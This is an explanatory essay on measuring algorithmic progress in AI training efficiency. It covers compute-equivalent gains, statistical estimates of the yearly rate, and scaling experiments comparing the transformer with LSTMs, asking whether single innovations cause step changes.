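# How often a single innovation causes a step change in AI training efficiency

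## What counts as a step change in training efficiency, and how it is measured

AI training efficiency is measured by how much computation a developer needs to bring a model to a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is an improvement of nearly 3× a year. Well-known inventions behind this improvement include the transformer, the network design under almost every current language model; mixture of experts, a variant in which only part of the network works on any given word; and FlashAttention, a faster way to run one of the transformer's main calculations. Developers have also found better ways to divide a computing budget between model size and data, and they use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger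 one.

An average efficiency gain of 3× a year could come from hundreds of small refinements or a handful of large inventions. If single inventions have often cut the computation required for training tenfold within months, another one could let many more developers train powerful models before anyone had prepared. Forecasts of a sudden jump need other evidence if such inventions are rare.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

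A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set most of them during pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. The model's average prediction error is called its loss, and a lower loss is better.

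Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts it, as most researchers do, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A useful approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps records of AI training, is Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

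Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and researchers describe the pattern with fitted formulas known as scaling laws. The form that Ho and colleagues start from is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. If a developer divides the compute budget C well between parameters and data, the formula reduces to L − E = k × C^(−a), where k and a are constants.

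The exponent a is small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a well-known early estimate of 0.050 for loss against compute, and stresses that the law is useful because it holds over many orders of magnitude. With that exponent, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Even an invention that lowers the loss by just 3.4% at a fixed compute budget is therefore as useful as doubling the compute. This is why researchers prefer to express an invention's value in compute.

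### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain, the unit that most later work uses. To calculate it, researchers train a model with compute C using the new technique, record its performance, and estimate the compute C′ that the old technique would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C.

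In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters, helped by a second model that rated its candidate answers, beat an unassisted model with 175 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. That figure is a lower bound on the gain, because matching the smaller model's score would have required an even larger unassisted model, which nobody had trained.

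A single number of this kind is enough if the gain is the same at every compute budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption and made the gain a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

Suppose an old method's reducible loss, the part above E, falls as C^(−0.06). A new method has the same exponent but 13% lower reducible loss at every budget. The gain is then scale-invariant, with f(C) = 10 everywhere. The new method needs 10^19 FLOP to match the old one at 10^20, and 10^23 to match it at 10^24.

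Now suppose that the new method merely equals the old one at 10^16 FLOP but has a steeper exponent, 0.08. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (C/10^16)^(1 − 0.06/0.08) = (C/10^16)^0.25

The gain is scale-dependent, rising from 1× (no gain) at 10^16 FLOP to 10× at 10^20 and 100× at 10^24. Below 10^16, the new method is worse. These numbers are plausible. The gain in this example grows as compute to the power 0.25, and the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to the transformer and to an LSTM, the recurrent network that preceded it, give a power of 0.28.

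Each of these methods is a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the sketches below, O marks the old method, N the new one, and X a point where the two overlap. Points in the same row have the same loss, so the horizontal distance from N to O shows the gain.

```
Constant gain: parallel lines

reducible loss (log scale)
  |     N   O
  |             N   O
  |                     N   O
  |                             N   O
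  +--------------------------------------
    10^16   10^18   10^20   10^22   10^24
         training compute (log scale)


Growing gain: the new line is steeper

reducible loss (log scale)
  | X
  |       N O
  |             N   O
  |                   N     O
  |                         N       O
  +--------------------------------------
    10^16   10^18   10^20   10^22   10^24
         training compute (log scale)
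```

A researcher who compared each of the two new methods with the old one at 10^20 FLOP would measure a 10× gain both times and could not tell which method would give a 100× gain later. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one test is enough to measure an invention's gain if the gain is known to be constant, but a gain that changes with scale must be tested at many compute budgets.

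Davidson and colleagues noticed that a gain that grows with scale is also ambiguous, because its size depends on which method's budget is fixed. Their recipe fixes the new method's budget, whereas f(C) fixes the old method's. In the growing example, the new method needs 10^19 FLOP to match the old method at 10^20, a gain of 10×. But 10^20 FLOP spent on the new method match about 2.2 × 10^21 spent on the old, a gain of about 22×. Both are correct values for the gain at 10^20 FLOP, so a figure for a scale-dependent gain means little unless it comes with a budget and the method that budget belongs to.

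The figure also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method against which the gain is measured. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, so the growing gain in the example rises by about 1.5× a year because of larger budgets, with no new invention. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, since they treat the benefit of mixture of experts as a constant 2×.

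The choice of performance measure can distort a gain even more. Davidson and colleagues studied a language model that Google had trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. They estimated from a fitted curve that the extra training was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 1,700 on one mathematics benchmark and by 5 on another. They regard some of their highest estimates as implausible. When additional compute barely raises a test score, any improvement appears equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Loss is less prone to this problem, but it leaves out most of what users care about.

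### Operations, time, money and use

Compute-equivalent gain is about doing fewer operations. It is easy to confuse this with three other savings.

Wall-clock time can fall while the number of operations stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues classify FlashAttention this way. It cuts time and energy but not the number of operations, so by a strict count its compute-equivalent gain is zero. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists it among the advances that improve efficiency at every scale. It also credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with a gain of about 11× over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train and Llama took 30.8 million. But chip-hours also depend on the chip and on how fully the software uses it, and Sanderson and colleagues name the difference in chips as a confounder. Time still matters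 because a developer with a deadline and faster code can fit more operations into the same months. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling of training since 2018 to longer runs.

The cost of a training run is a separate measure, because it also depends on chip prices. According to Epoch AI, the computing performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the chips for an identical training run would cost about a third less after one year, even if the training method stayed the same.

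The price of inference, which means using a model after it has been trained, has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year for a fixed level of performance, depending on the task and the level. These figures are much larger than the gains in training efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that they also include the effects of better hardware, changes in pricing, distillation and overtraining. Overtraining makes a model cheaper to run but its training less efficient, because a small model is given far more data than would be the best use of the training budget alone. The developer uses extra compute once to save a little on every later answer, which *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes as sensible when demand is high.

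A method can also save training compute by using more compute to answer each question. In the mathematics case above, the small model wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem and the second model rated them all. Davidson and colleagues estimate that answering this way takes about 200 times as much compute as before. The gain of more than 26× in training compute is real, but a company with millions of users might well decline it because of the extra compute needed for every answer.

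### From size to suddenness

A 10× gain would be a revolution in a field that improves by 2% a year. In one that improves by 3× a year it is about two years of ordinary progress arriving early. To compare the two, one can express the gain in years of prior trend, the time that the earlier rate of progress would have needed to produce it:

years = ln(gain) / ln(annual growth factor)

If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a 2× gain equals 0.6 years of progress, a 10× gain 2.1 years, and a 60× gain 3.7 years. A step change is a gain from one identifiable innovation that is large when measured in years of progress. The threshold for "large" is a choice, and anyone who uses the term has to state it.

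What counts as a step change depends on the assumed rate of progress. A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter gave a best guess of 10× a year for software progress across all stages of training, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×.

| Gain | Years if the prior rate is 2× a year | Years at 3× a year | Years at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 60× | 5.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

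Ideally, the growth factor comes from the years just before the innovation. The 3× figure is an average based on data from 2012 to 2023, so it includes any gains from the transformer, which appeared in 2017. Using it to judge the transformer makes the prior trend look faster and the transformer's effect less sudden.

Measuring jumps in years has a longer history outside machine learning. The research group AI Impacts used this measure to study ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the time that has passed since the previous measurement. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and now jumps to 800. The jump is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The same subtraction applies to training methods. A gain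 worth 3.7 years of progress that developers adopt over three years puts the field only about eight months ahead of schedule.

AI Impacts called a discontinuity substantial if it equaled ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equaled a hundred. Those thresholds are too high for a field that improves as quickly as AI training. At 3× a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 59,000, which is more than the entire efficiency gain of roughly 22,000× from 2012 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues cite from Ho's group. A threshold that a single training innovation could plausibly reach has to be a few years of progress at most.

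Scale-dependent gains look fairly modest by this measure. In the example above, the gain rises from 10× to 100× as budgets grow from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP, which takes nearly six years at 5× a year. That tenfold rise equals 2.1 years of progress at the prior trend, so it is slower than the trend itself. Only the gain at the budgets in use when developers switched methods could have been a sudden jump.

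### Counting step changes

Three criteria apply to each candidate, namely the size of the gain, its suddenness, and how widely developers adopted it. The size is stated for a particular budget and reference algorithm, and the suddenness is the number of years the prior trend would have taken to produce the same gain. Adoption matters because a 10× gain that stays in a research paper does not improve the field's efficiency. Some gains are also limited to certain models. Davidson and colleagues observe that distillation from a stronger teacher cannot improve the largest models, which have no larger model to learn from.

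A base rate is how often an event of a given size has occurred, per year or per innovation, in a defined set of past cases. Results for individual inventions are not enough to calculate one. The calculation also requires a threshold, such as "at least 10×" or "at least two years of prior trend", a list of cases with a rule for inclusion, and an observation period that includes years when no innovation met the threshold.

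Most of the difficulty is in choosing which innovations to list. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 technological trends picked because they looked likely to contain jumps, so it offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Famous AI inventions are a similarly biased sample, since people remember the large ones. Adding minor innovations to a list lowers the share that are step changes, but not the number of step changes per year. Suppose that two innovations passed the threshold in ten years. If the list has 20 entries, one innovation in ten was a step change. If a researcher extends the list to 200 by adding forgotten minor tweaks, the share drops to one in a hundred. The rate per year is 0.2 in both cases, and it is correct as long as the list includes every large gain.

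## Statistical studies of published models

Expressing a gain in years of prior trend requires an estimate of that trend, which researchers usually get by comparing published models of different ages. They estimate how much of the improvement came from growth in training compute and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital do not account for. The remainder also includes the effects of anything the researchers did not measure, which causes most of the disagreement about the yearly rate.

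### Image recognition

The first well-known estimate, in Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), used little statistics. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of networks, mostly from open-source code, until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, and counted the operations this took. AlexNet is the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks with its results in classifying ImageNet photographs. By 2019 the best network needed 44× less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7× a year.

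Because they measured individual networks, their record shows how large each advance was:

| Record-setting network | Year | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44× | 1.8× |

No advance in the table looks like a tenfold jump. The largest, GoogLeNet's 4.3×, equals 2.8 years of progress at the average rate. It came two years after AlexNet, so it put the field about ten months ahead of that rate. The next 4.9× improvement, up to the first ShuffleNet, took three years, almost exactly as long as it would have at the average rate.

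Some of these advances are no bigger than the measurement error. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a network learns, the measured efficiency of many networks rose by 2× to 4×. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its creators had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The networks also combine several ideas. One is batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors reported that it cut the compute needed to reach a different accuracy target by 14×, but it is unclear how much of that carries over to the AlexNet target.

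The method can also miss step changes because it starts measuring only once a model has reached the chosen performance. It therefore leaves out whatever AlexNet contributed by reaching it first. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first-time achievements account for more progress than later efficiency gains do.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the compute a network needed to classify 60% of ImageNet images correctly on its first guess halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months. Early networks could barely reach 88% with any amount of compute, so the apparent saving is very large.

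Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarizes a study that avoided picking one accuracy target by fitting a formula to the published results of more than 100 image classifiers. The formula predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year. The ratio of the fitted coefficients for year and compute shows how much extra compute would match a year of better methods. The study estimated that required compute halved every nine months, a 2.5× improvement per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which includes the earlier 16-month figure. The summary attributes about 45% of the progress in image classification to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

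The formula assumes a constant yearly rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate each year separately but had too few models, especially early ones. They warn readers not to conclude that progress was constant.

### Language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both built from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. All three measure how well a model predicts text, so the results convert directly into loss. For 231 of the models, they also had the publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size.

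They began with the scaling law for loss in terms of parameters N and training tokens D, and replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y0))

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the publication date and Y0 is a reference year. The growth rates g_N and g_D measure how much more effective better methods make each parameter and each token per year. The formula omits the irreducible loss E because it could not be estimated reliably from the data, and including it hardly changed the result. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

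The published coefficients give g_N ≈ 0.06 and g_D ≈ 0.90, which sum to 0.96 a year. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6×, each year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.7 months. The researchers also refitted the model to many random resamples of the data and reported a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

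Only the sum of the growth rates for parameters and data is reliable. Neither rate differs significantly from zero, because a higher estimate for one comes with a lower estimate for the other. The sum was more consistent across different formulas. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 specifications, and the ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months for the compute needed to reach a given performance. As a cruder check, they looked for later models that matched Megatron-LM, GPT-2 or Gopher with less compute, and found halving times of 15, 6 and 7 months, respectively.

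The often-quoted total of 22,000× extrapolates this rate from 2014, the year of the earliest model with known training compute, to 2023. Small differences in the rate compound into huge differences in the total. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190×, and one of 4.5 months gives about 17 million×. Ho and colleagues report no gain as large as 10,000× in their data. They also do not think it has been shown that modern methods would let a tiny model match a very large one, because many innovations help less, or not at all, at small scale.

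### Why a smooth fit hides steps

These formulas assume that efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate, so fitting them gives a single growth rate whether progress was steady or came in jumps. That rate also includes any scale-dependent gains that rose only because training budgets grew.

Suppose efficiency doubled every year for ten years, and one invention midway through suddenly multiplied it by a further 15. If researchers had perfect measurements of models spread evenly over the decade, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency would show progress of 3× a year. Steady progress of 3× a year, with no large inventions, would produce the same fitted rate. The line would also imply a total gain of 59,000×, when the true gain was about 15,000×.

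A step puts models from just before it below the line and models from just after it above, in this example by a factor of 3.9 in effective compute on either side. But with the exponent of about 1/20 that Ho and colleagues estimated, a factor of 3.9 changes a loss of 3 by only 0.2. Their preferred formula was typically off by about 0.22 when predicting the loss of a model it had not been fitted to. Averaging over many models would reduce that noise, but they had few models from before 2017, and new methods tended to appear together with bigger training runs.

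"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tested whether the rate of progress had changed by allowing one rate before a cutoff year and another after it. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, the year of the transformer, and only slightly faster after the other cutoffs. This is weak evidence for a step change, because the test looks for a lasting change of pace rather than a one-time jump, and the paper describes it as underpowered. The researchers had to add a special term to the formula to estimate the transformer's effect (a median of 7.2×). For individual innovations in general, they recommend experiments.

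### Whitfill's objection

The formula also treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better methods than others, and that developers choose their budgets with their own methods in mind. The resulting bias can make estimates of algorithmic progress too high or too low.

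If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes part of the effect of their skill to the data. It then overestimates the benefit of scaling and underestimates progress in methods. These errors reverse if a developer with excellent methods can get the best results with a modest dataset while weaker rivals compensate with very large ones.

Whitfill suspects the second case. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method is fixed so skill cannot affect the result, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 cuts the rate to about a ninth. In simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when the correlation between skill and data was −0.5, and as 16.5% when it was +0.5.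 These results depend on how much developers differ in skill, which Whitfill had to assume.

A ninefold reduction would lower the estimated rate of progress from nearly 3× a year to about 12% a year. A 10× invention would then be worth about 21 years of prior trend instead of two. But nine years of progress would total only 2.7×, which is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown calculated that the transformer matched a system from one year earlier with 9× less compute. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and accepts that the exponents could differ for other reasons. One possible reason is the range of the data, since about 80% of the language models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where the two scaling laws are hard to tell apart.

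Later work confirms the premise that developers differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its developer and one of three release periods. Progress shared by all developers was 7.5× between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the annual rate was roughly 3.5×. This is close to the older estimates, even after allowing for differences between developers.

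Those differences were large. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even after the researchers accounted for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. With that much variation, an invention that made a single model 10 times as efficient would not stand out. The correction for developers is also incomplete, because a company can still choose a smaller budget for a model that it knows has a good training recipe.

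### Estimates since 2025

Text-prediction tests measure little of what recent models can do, and most other benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. This is possible because some models were tested on more than one benchmark, and the scores of models that took both an easy test and a hard one show how the two tests compare.

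They then estimated how much extra compute raises capability, using only models from the same family, such as the four sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Models in a family share a training method, which avoids much of the problem that Whitfill described. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units of capability on average, while better methods added 0.297 units a year at the frontier. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

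The 0.168 is the weak point because it comes from only three families. Using Llama 2 alone implies a gain of 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone implies 20×. Other ways of analyzing the data gave central estimates from 2.7× to 20×. The researchers also looked for a break in the trend and found that frontier capability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But this overall growth in capability includes the effect of larger budgets, and the researchers' procedure also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

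Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got higher numbers by asking how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low training compute. The median slope was 16× a year and a weighted average was nearly 60×. Each line uses at most eight models, and the slopes range from 2× to 30,000× a year. Followers can also train on the outputs of the leading model, so this rate reflects how fast capabilities spread more than how fast methods improve at the frontier. Scher's overall guess for the next year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

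Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 language-model study, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in 2026. He called Whitfill's critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, and he used updated data to widen the paper's interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year. He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods support this and some of the comparisons are simple. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which suggests 2× to 5× a year. His best guess of 10× a year is a judgment, not a fitted estimate, and he suspects much of the gain comes from better data.

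| Estimate | Models | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language, 2022–2025 | 3.5× | none given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
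| Scher, overall guess | Language, catching up | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Language, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Publications from later in 2026 mostly reuse these numbers. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the range as 3× to 60× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 3× for algorithms by the growth in hardware and spending to get about 10× a year. This total is easy to confuse with Ho's 10×, which is for software alone. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combined the estimates for images and language with a third, based on the price of answering graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell by 3.2× a year for models that anyone can download. The agreement is encouraging, although inference prices measure training efficiency only indirectly.

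Progress may have sped up, or the higher estimates may only count more kinds of improvement. Either way, they cover too late a period to be a baseline for the transformer, and data on language models from before 2017 are sparse. Image recognition provides a rough substitute. Its training efficiency rose 21× in the five years to 2017, or 1.8× a year. At that pace, an invention that raised efficiency 10× would have equalled 3.8 years of progress.

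## The transformer: scaling experiments against recurrent networks

Google researchers introduced the transformer in June 2017, and within about three years it had displaced recurrent networks in nearly all large language models. It is the most likely candidate for a single invention that caused a step change in training efficiency. Estimates of its compute-equivalent gain range from about 5× to several hundred. They differ mostly because they use different compute budgets and compare the transformer with different older networks.

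### How the two networks process text

Before 2017, the usual recurrent network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one token at a time. It carries two lists of numbers from each token to the next: a cell state c, which acts as long-term memory, and a hidden state h, which the rest of the network uses. At token t the calculation has three steps:

1. The network combines the new token with the previous hidden state. From these it calculates some candidate content g and three sets of "gates", f, i and o, whose values lie between 0 and 1.
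2. It updates the memory with c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t. The gate f controls how much old memory remains, and i controls how much new content enters.
3. It calculates the new hidden state, h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t), and predicts the next token from it.

When f is close to 1, information passes along almost unchanged, so an LSTM can retain a detail for longer than simpler recurrent networks can. But the network can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499, which leaves a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once partly idle. The memory also has a fixed size, however long the text is, and information from the first token reaches the 500th only if it is retained through 499 updates.

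The transformer replaces this chain with self-attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, described with three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the network multiplies that position's query by the key of every position it may use, which gives a relevance score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result for that position is the weighted average of the values. For all positions together, the formula is

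Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. Dividing by √d_k stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. In a language model, the network blocks attention to later positions, since it could otherwise copy the token it should predict.

No position has to wait for its neighbor's result. During training, when the whole text is already known, the network can therefore handle every position at once. (When it writes an answer, it still produces one token after another.) Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer for a text of n tokens and a network of width d:

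| Layer | Operations grow with | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | constant |

A self-attention layer takes fewer operations than a recurrent layer only when the number of tokens in the text is smaller than the network's width. With a width of 1,000, self-attention needs a tenth as many operations for 100 tokens but 100 times as many for 100,000 tokens.

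There are two reasons to expect the transformer's advantage to increase with the training budget. First, large runs use many chips, which a transformer can keep busy more easily, although this saves time rather than operations. Second, the transformer may also save more operations as models grow. A small model mostly learns short-range patterns, such as which words often follow each other, and an LSTM's memory is good enough for those. Once a bigger model has learned them, further improvement depends more on connections across long stretches of text, where the transformer's short paths between distant words help. This is a plausible explanation of the results below, but the experiments do not test it directly.

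### The 2017 translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. The smaller of their two transformers took 12 hours to train on eight chips, and the larger took three and a half days.

| Task and earlier system | Earlier score | Earlier training FLOP | Transformer score | Transformer training FLOP | Ratio |
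|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, best single model | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 27.3 (smaller) | 3.3 × 10^18 | 6× |
| German, best ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 27.3 (smaller) | 3.3 × 10^18 | 23× |
| French, best single model | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 41.8 (larger) | 2.3 × 10^19 | 5× |
| French, best ensemble | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 41.8 (larger) | 2.3 × 10^19 | 52× |

Sanderson and colleagues used the two ensemble rows to estimate a gain of 20× to 50×. (They describe the 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP system as an English–French model, but it translated into German.) An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models, and the ensembles in this comparison took about eight times as much compute as the corresponding single models. For the German system in the table, the extra compute raised the score by only 1.2 points. Ensembling uses training compute inefficiently, so much of the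 estimated gain reflects the inefficiency of ensembles rather than that of the older networks.

The single-model ratios of 5× and 6× are fairer. They are also lower bounds, because the transformers scored higher than the systems they were compared with. But the smaller transformer scored 38.1 on French, below every earlier system listed for that task, so the gain did not appear at every size.

The operation counts are also rough. Vaswani and colleagues estimated them by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip. If a recurrent network left its chips partly idle, this method would count operations that the chips never performed, so some of the transformer's apparent saving in compute may be a saving in time.

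Better training techniques explain another part of the transformer's lead. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) applied techniques from the newer systems to a recurrent network, which then outperformed the original transformer on both translation tasks. This does not show that recurrence was equally efficient. According to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), the improved network gave up computational efficiency for quality and borrowed, among other techniques, the transformer's practice of running several attention calculations side by side.

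### Measuring the gap at different budgets

Translation systems from 2017 show the transformer's efficiency gain at only one or two training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, at a range of sizes to find out how the gain changes with scale. All of their models were tiny by current standards, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 million to 20.5 million for the LSTMs.

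The experiments used an LSTM design from a 2017 study of well-tuned recurrent networks. The LSTM had one layer because one layer beat two at both the smallest and the largest sizes tested. The experiments also left out dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing a small dataset. With plentiful web text, dropout did more harm than good, and removing it lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

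The researchers put the same effort into tuning both families. They tried a range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) at several model sizes, narrowed the search around the best rates, and used the resulting trend to set the rate for the other sizes. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget from 10^16 FLOP upward.

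The reducible loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Lowering it from 3.4 to 2.5 therefore takes about 27 times as much compute with the transformer and about 98 times as much with the LSTM. The transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of 3.6 over that range, in line with the increase from 7.9× at the first threshold to 29× at the second that Gundlach and colleagues report.

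They extended the two curves to estimate a gap of about 77× at 2017 compute budgets and 352× at 2023 budgets. The 352× figure is for a transformer trained using an early, inefficient rule for dividing compute between model size and data, so it excludes the later gain from correcting that rule.

The growth seems to come from the change in architecture rather than later refinements. A transformer with four components reverted to older versions had nearly the same exponent as the modern one.

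These numbers come from the version of November 2026. Those in the first version, from 2025, were different:

| LSTM-to-transformer gap | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Reducible loss of 2.5 | 26× | 29× |
| 2017 budgets, extrapolated | 91× | 77× |
| 2023 budgets, extrapolated | 725× | 352× |

Commentary on the paper, including Forethought's notes from August 2026, often uses the older figures. The abstract on the ICML website still gives Gundlach and colleagues' earlier total for all innovations, 6,930×, which they have since lowered to 3,360×.

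### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM in the first version had 11.2 million parameters, and the revision roughly doubled the range of LSTM sizes. The gaps at the two loss thresholds rose slightly, but the estimate for 2023 fell by half. Since modest changes to small experiments can have this much effect, 352× is good evidence of a large gap at 2023 budgets but poor evidence of its exact size.

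The comparison requires extrapolating the curves far beyond the experiments. At the 40 training tokens per parameter that Gundlach and colleagues used, their largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The first version of their paper put the 2023 frontier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 65,000 times as much. With the fitted exponents, the gap between LSTMs and transformers grows 25× across five orders of magnitude of compute. It would grow only 13× if the LSTM's exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, and 46× if it were 0.062.

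The fit also assumes that both networks approach the same irreducible loss. If the LSTM leveled off at a higher loss, no amount of compute would let it match a transformer that had gone below that level, and the gain there would have no finite value.

A better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap. The improvement from 6.5 to 5.9 after the researchers turned off dropout is equivalent to using about 8× the compute on their LSTM curve, which is as large as the whole gap measured at the easier threshold. They found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas transformers have had years of such attention. They accept that a thorough search at every size might produce a better exponent for LSTMs.

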